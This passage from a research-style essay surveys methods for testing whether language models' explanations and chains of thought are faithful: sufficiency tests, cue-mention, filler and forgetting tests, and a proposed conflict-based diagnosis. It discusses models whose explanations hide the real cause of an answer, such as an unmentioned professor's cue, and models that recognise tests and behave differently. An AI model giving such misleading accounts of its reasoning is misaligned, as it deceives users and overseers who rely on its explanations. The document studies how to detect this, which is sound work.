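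*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) scored the three factors that eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models cited as most important. The scores followed a similar pattern whether the experimenters replaced a factor or blanked it out. But stronger changes gave higher necessity scores, so a score depends on the kind of edit.

*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) defines sufficiency for free-text explanations, which don't list the input words to keep, in terms of the other inputs that could have had the same explanation. The explanation is sufficient if the model would give the same distribution of answers for all of those inputs.

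Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which inputs are possible. Suppose a bank's classifier rejects applicants who have been bankrupt, or who have both a low income and large debts. If every applicant with a low income also has large debts, "low income" is a sufficient explanation for a rejection. If some applicants have a low income but no debts or past bankruptcy, it isn't sufficient, because the classifier accepts them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation that doesn't completely determine the output can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

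So the experimenter has to choose a distribution. Nguyen and colleagues take it from the model itself, in a test called SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency):

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Given the explanation, the model writes alternative inputs that could have led to it.
3. The model answers each alternative input.
4. The experimenter compares these answers with the original output.

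The alternatives are whole inputs that are plausible under the model, not fragments. Unlike a planted-cue test, the procedure doesn't require the experimenter to guess in advance which bias to look for. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, it also uses the content of the explanation, which CC-SHAP does not.

The explanations tested were generally insufficient, even though the model had chosen the inputs. Scores had little to do with a model's size or accuracy. Where a targeted test was possible, its results agreed with SCSuff's. The network's activations at the final token also predicted which explanations would score highest and lowest.

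If the model writes the inputs, the test can miss an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a model prefers women for nursing jobs but explains its choice by skill. If it writes only female candidates, the test can't show that gender affects its choices. A high score is therefore less informative than a low one. Testing for sufficiency also can't settle claims about steps, because "rent is over 40% of income" is sufficient for rejection by either rent program.

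### When tests disagree about the same explanation

In their reply to Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava applied two other tests to chains of thought that had failed a cue-mention test. One was the filler test. The other, from Tutek and colleagues, involves training the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and then asking it the question again without a chain of thought. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the answer changes for at least one forgotten step.

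The filler test passed more than 20% of these chains of thought in many settings, and 60% for Llama 3.2 3B when black squares marked the cued answer. For the same model, the forgetting test passed at least half of the chains it could assess, on every task and with every cue. For Gemma 3 4B, the filler test passed more chains and the forgetting test passed fewer.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a chain of thought can influence the answer and still leave out a cue. Passing the filler test therefore doesn't contradict failing the cue test. But the filler test here was a yes-or-no version, which did no better than chance when Zaman and Srivastava tried it with Qwen, so its results deserve little weight. Barez and colleagues accept that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but respond that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

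The designs of the filler and forgetting tests tend to make them conflict. The forgetting test can assess only cases in which the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. In those cases, replacing the text with dots will usually leave the answer unchanged, so the text will count as unfaithful under the filler test.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on one test and then measured the others, to see whether the tests share a common property. If the four tests that alter the chain of thought all measured the same thing, training for one should nearly always improve the rest. It improved another of the four in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, where chance would give about 36 in each case.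 Training for the forgetting test carried over more reliably and raised scores on tests of the other kind in 47 of 55 comparisons. These counts include improvements of any size.

### What a new method would have to show

Diagnosis has to identify the false claim in an explanation, which takes more than ranking two explanations. The question about Baldwin and Eastwood could be adapted to test this. Suppose a model uses the figures 3 for Baldwin's children and 7 for Eastwood's, but its explanation gives 4 and 7. The original question can't expose the error, since 3 and 4 are both less than 7. If the experimenter changes Eastwood's number to 3, the explanation predicts that the model will answer "Yes", because 4 is more than 3, but the model will answer "No", because it uses 3 for Baldwin. The conflict contains the claim about Baldwin and the assumption that the edit worked, but not the claim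 about Eastwood's original number.

Over many such cases, researchers could count how often the leading diagnosis includes the false claim and how often it wrongly includes a true one. They need both counts because a method that marked every claim as false would never miss a false one. They should also make some of the edits faulty on purpose, and record which ones, to test whether the method can identify the edit as the source of the error instead of the explanation.

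The cases should also include explanations citing facts that are true but did not affect the model's decision. For example, an experimenter could instruct a model to decide loan applications by postcode, confirm that it does, and then run the faithfulness test on an explanation that cites the applicant's income, which is low but had no effect.

On simple pairs like the Rihanna ones, diagnosis should at least match the filler test's 0.828 and 0.893, and beat a program that only checks whether the explanation agrees with the prompt. The researchers should set the scoring rules before seeing the results, and use several models and tasks.

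## What would diagnosis add to counterfactual tests, and where would it fail?

Most tests of self-explanations score a model or an explanation. Diagnosis would list the claims that could be false, along with any faults in the experiments that could have produced the same results. CHIVE, in which an agent edits prompts to find the cause of puzzling behaviour, lies between the two.

| | Cue-mention test | *Walk the Talk?* | CHIVE | Diagnosis |
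|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | The cue changes the answer and the explanation doesn't credit it | Explanations cite the wrong concepts | An edit doesn't have the effect that a hypothesis predicts | Assumptions jointly predict an answer that the model doesn't give |
| What gets the blame | The whole explanation | Explanations in general, with patterns by concept | The hypothesis | A set of claims and assumptions about the test |
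| Faults in the test | Researchers check for them separately, if at all | The method takes clean edits for granted | Filters remove doubtful edits | They are suspects, like the claims |
| Combining results | An average | A statistical model of the whole dataset | The agent's judgement, then a judge's score | One diagnosis has to fit every result |
| Next experiment | Fixed in advance | Fixed, one concept at a time | The agent's choice | The one with the most expected information |
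| Stopping | End of the dataset | End of the dataset | After 5 to 15 experiments | When one diagnosis is probable enough, or no affordable experiment would separate the rest |

A score can hide differences that matter to a reader. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counts a chain of thought as unfaithful whether it never mentions the cue or mentions it without giving it as a reason. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* sets three requirements: the text must contain enough information to determine the answer, nothing relevant in the prompt may affect the answer except through the text, and the answer must depend on the text. The requirements are logically independent, so a diagnostician would make each one a separate assumption.

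A score is better for some purposes, such as choosing between two models. A bank making that choice wants to know how often each model misleads its readers, which it can't learn from a diagnosis of one explanation. Diagnosis is more useful to someone who has to decide what to believe about a single answer.

### An unmentioned cue as a diagnosis

Suppose a model picks option 1, then switches to option 2 when the experimenters add a professor's endorsement of option 2. Its chain of thought gives a fact from the question as the reason and never mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava found many cases of this kind. To derive a contradiction, we need three assumptions:

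- K: if the professor's opinion affected the answer, the explanation says so.
- J: the judge, a language model that reads the explanation, correctly reported that it doesn't credit the opinion.
- C: the opinion caused the switch, and the two answers didn't differ by chance.

If all three were true, the judge would have found that the explanation credited the professor's opinion. The conflict is therefore {K, J, C}, and the minimal diagnoses are {K}, {J} and {C}. Diagnosis {K} is equally consistent with a model that is hiding the professor's influence and an explanation that was never meant to be complete. The stated fact isn't in the conflict, so it may still be one of the model's reasons.

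The verdict changes if the explanation makes a stronger claim, R, that the fact was enough to make the model pick option 2 whatever else the prompt contained. The original prompt also contained the fact, and the model picked option 1, so {R, C} is a second conflict. The minimal diagnoses are now {C}, {R, K} and {R, J}. If the experimenters can rule out chance, they can conclude that R is false without knowing whether the explanation mentioned the professor.

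{J} deserves some weight. The judge in Zaman and Srivastava's study agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. If these figures describe the same sample, about one in eight of its "no mention" verdicts was wrong. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions didn't change.

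*What Would Falsify It?* has a more reliable detector. Eftekharizadeh screened 8,464 explanations by several methods and found only eight mentions that the detector had missed. Seven of those eight explanations were cut off by a 48-token limit just before they named the cue, so K is doubtful for a different reason, because some explanations had no room to be complete. C also fails in some cases. Without any cue, the three main models picked the wrong option that the cue would have named about 22% of the time, so roughly a quarter of the answers that matched the cue would probably have been the same anyway.

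Zaman and Srivastava's evidence that an unmentioned cue can act through the chain of thought comes from a further experiment. They swapped prompts and chains of thought between runs with and without the cue, and measured the probability p of the cued option:

- direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Here x is the prompt without the cue, x′ is the prompt with it, and c and c′ are the chains of thought the model wrote for each. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every dataset. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model from different points in its reasoning to find where in the text a cue has its effect. A cue might distort one step, early or late, or slightly bias many steps.

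### Testing several factors at once

The bank's classifier rejected an applicant on two separate grounds, so no single edit changed its decision. Edits to sets of factors would have revealed both grounds, but the number of sets grows quickly:

| Factors | Single edits | Pairs | Every non-empty combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |

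With 30 responses per edit, testing ten factors takes 300 responses for the single edits, 1,350 for the pairs and 30,690 for every combination. These counts assume only one alternative value for each factor, and more values would require more responses. A CHIVE investigation with 15 edits uses 450 responses.

One way to find a set of factors that matters with fewer responses is to edit all the factors at once and, if the decision changes, restore them one at a time, leaving a factor restored only if the decision stays changed. For the bank's applicant, editing all three features gives an approval. Restoring the bankruptcy brings back the rejection, so the experimenter edits it again. Restoring the low income makes no difference, so it stays restored. Restoring the debts as well brings back the rejection, so the experimenter edits them again. Changing the bankruptcy and the debts together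 is therefore enough for an approval. With ten factors, this method takes 11 edits, or 330 responses. It finds only one such set, and it can go wrong if one edit undoes the effect of another.

Another option is to edit random combinations of features. Across all combinations of the other two features, removing the bankruptcy changes the bank's decision in three cases out of four, and removing the low income changes it in one out of four. Both features therefore affect the decision on average, although editing either one alone in the original application does not change it.

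*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models. It hides random sets of words or sentences, records how the output changes, and fits decision trees to predict the changes. In the paper's data, when several features have a strong joint effect, smaller sets of those features usually do too, and the method relies on this pattern. It needed about a tenth as many runs as an earlier method, which took some 20,000 runs for 100 features. Its predictions were 15% to 25% better than those of a method that scores each feature separately. The largest number of runs tested, 8n log₂ n for n features, would come to 266 for ten factors, but the tests covered only inputs with at least 60 features.

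Random combinations of edits can miss some rules. Suppose a model rejects any application that states the income twice with different figures. In random combinations, editing one figure creates a mismatch as often as it removes one, so the average effect is zero. A single edit to the original application would expose this rule, so it makes sense to use both methods.

### Where diagnosis could fail

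An engineer has a circuit diagram, and the formal methods that Marques-Silva surveys start from a full description of the classifier, but nobody has the equivalent for a language model. Someone therefore has to write the rules that turn claims into predictions, and a bad rule can make a true claim look false. The experimenter can treat doubtful rules as suspects too, but this increases the number of possible diagnoses. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) bases its diagnosis on a trained neural network instead of hand-written logic. Something similar might work here, but a network that predicts a language model's answers would make its own mistakes, and those would have to count as suspects too.

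Overlapping claims are easier to handle. If an explanation cites both "low income" and "weak finances", any edit to the income affects both. The experimenter can write the overlap into the system description and use the program that He and colleagues built to find contradictions between claims before running any experiments. By their analysis, the difficulty depends mainly on how entangled the contradictions are, not on the number of claims. Vague claims can be handled only if the model can give a definite criterion when asked.

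Leaving the true cause off the list of candidates is more dangerous, because it also affects which experiments look worthwhile. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a language model to play Twenty Questions by rewarding questions that separated the animals on a fixed list. When the list contained only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward. The trained model was worse at identifying other animals than it had been before training. It was also worse at identifying mammals than a model trained on a broader list. Similarly, an experimenter who hasn't listed the postcode as a possible cause will see no point in changing it.

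There are partial remedies for this. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found in *BED-LLM* that language models tend to be overconfident in a few hypotheses, so their program asks for a varied set after each answer and discards any that the answers so far contradict. The experimenter can also reserve some probability for an unknown cause, as the diagnostic program Sherlock does. If the results rule out every hypothesis on the list, the list is incomplete. But if a wrong hypothesis happens to fit all the results, the experimenter gets no warning.

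An edit may also change how the model reads the rest of the text. Making irrelevant edits of similar length, or making the same change in different words, helps detect this. In *Would this change your answer?*, a second agent remade each edit from only a description of it, and about 90% of the claims held up. These checks are good at catching accidental effects of an edit, but they can't separate linked factors such as age and experience. The experimenter should test such a pair as one factor and accept a less precise diagnosis.

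The model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Every prediction relies on the assumption, T, that the model behaves as usual, so {T} is a minimal diagnosis however many prompts the experimenter edits. Realistic edits to real prompts make T more plausible, and pairs of real records that differ in few features avoid edits, but neither can prove T. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers have looked for unspoken awareness of a test using tools that read activations, but without known answers to check against, it is hard to know how far to trust the results.

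Even if T is true, a claim can survive every experiment and still be false, especially if the experiments were easy to pass. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models a classic puzzle from psychology. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples and learns whether each one fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers that go up by two" might try only triples like 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes" every time, even if the rule is just "increasing numbers".

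The models often tested triples that fitted their current guess, and models that did this less tended to find the rule more often. Prompts to consider opposites or a complementary rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Tests of an explanation can avoid the same problem by using edits for which the claim and its rivals predict different answers, since passing tests that every rival would also pass is no evidence for the claim.

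### A program against an agent

Nobody appears to have compared calculated edits with an agent's own choices on self-explanations, but there is evidence from guessing games. Choudhury and colleagues' program for Twenty Questions asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

EIG(x) = H[p(y)] − Σ p(θ) H[p(y | θ, x)]

- x is the question, or in our case the edit.
- y is the answer, and H[p(y)] is the uncertainty about it beforehand.
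- θ is a hypothesis and p(θ) its current probability. The sum is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain, on average, if we knew which hypothesis was true.

The subtraction matters when answers vary even under a single hypothesis. In the paper's illustration, asking whether a hidden celebrity is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because the answer would be uncertain even if we knew who it was. If an edit leaves the loan decision at 50-50 under every hypothesis, the result is very uncertain but doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses. De Kleer and Williams's cost formula makes a similar correction for candidates that predict no value.

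The program's success rate was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than when the language model asked its own questions. With GPT-4o and animals, it rose from 45% to 93%. When GPT-4o saw the program's candidate questions but chose among them itself, it succeeded 70% of the time. So about half of the gain came from having good candidates and half from using the program's calculation to choose among them.

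Kriz and colleagues had less success with the same method. On a small reasoning model, it did only modestly better than letting the model ask its own questions. It also took 2,376 seconds per game, 61 times as long as the model they had trained to ask informative questions.

Agents also find some combinations hard to discover. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, had models work out which two of four objects switch on a machine. GPT-5 solved all 24 puzzles in which either object was enough, and 22 of the 24 in which the machine needed both. GPT-5 mini solved 23 of the first kind and 15 of the second. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work with the same pattern. When someone removes factors from a prompt, the either-is-enough case becomes the harder one, because removing a single factor leaves the output unchanged. These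 models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

A fair comparison needs models whose reasons are known. Experimenters could teach models to decide loan applications by hidden rules over ten factors, where the reason for a rejection is one factor, either of two, or two together. To confirm that a model follows its rule, they could run all 1,024 versions of an application once. As in the tests proposed earlier, some explanations would contain a false claim and some edits would be faulty. There would be four ways of choosing edits:

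- An agent invents its own, as in CHIVE.
- An agent picks from a list of candidate edits.
- A program picks from the same list by expected information gain.
- Chance picks from the same list.

The same program would then compute the diagnoses in all four conditions, so that only the choice of edits differed. Comparing the agent and the program on the same list would show how much the calculation itself adds. The experimenters should also try telling the agent to look for counterexamples, since that helped in the number puzzle.

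A comparison at equal cost should give each method the same amount of money rather than the same number of edits. That budget has to cover the model's responses, the agent's reasoning and the predictions of what each hypothesis implies. BED-LLM asks a language model for those predictions. In diagnosis, they follow from the rules in the system description, so computing them would cost little, but the budget should also include the cost of writing those rules.

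The main result would be how accurately the diagnoses in each condition identify false claims and faulty edits. With 400 explanations in each condition and success rates near 60%, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the experiment would probably detect a real gap of 10 points. Because the calculation depends on the starting probabilities and the list of reasons, the experimenters should repeat the comparison with misleading probabilities and with the true reason missing from the list.

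The program's advantage should be largest where either of two factors is enough on its own, or where some edits are faulty. If an agent that looks for counterexamples does just as well for the same money, there would be little reason to calculate the next edit. Experimenters could then let the agent choose the edits and use diagnosis only to work out which claims are consistent with the results.
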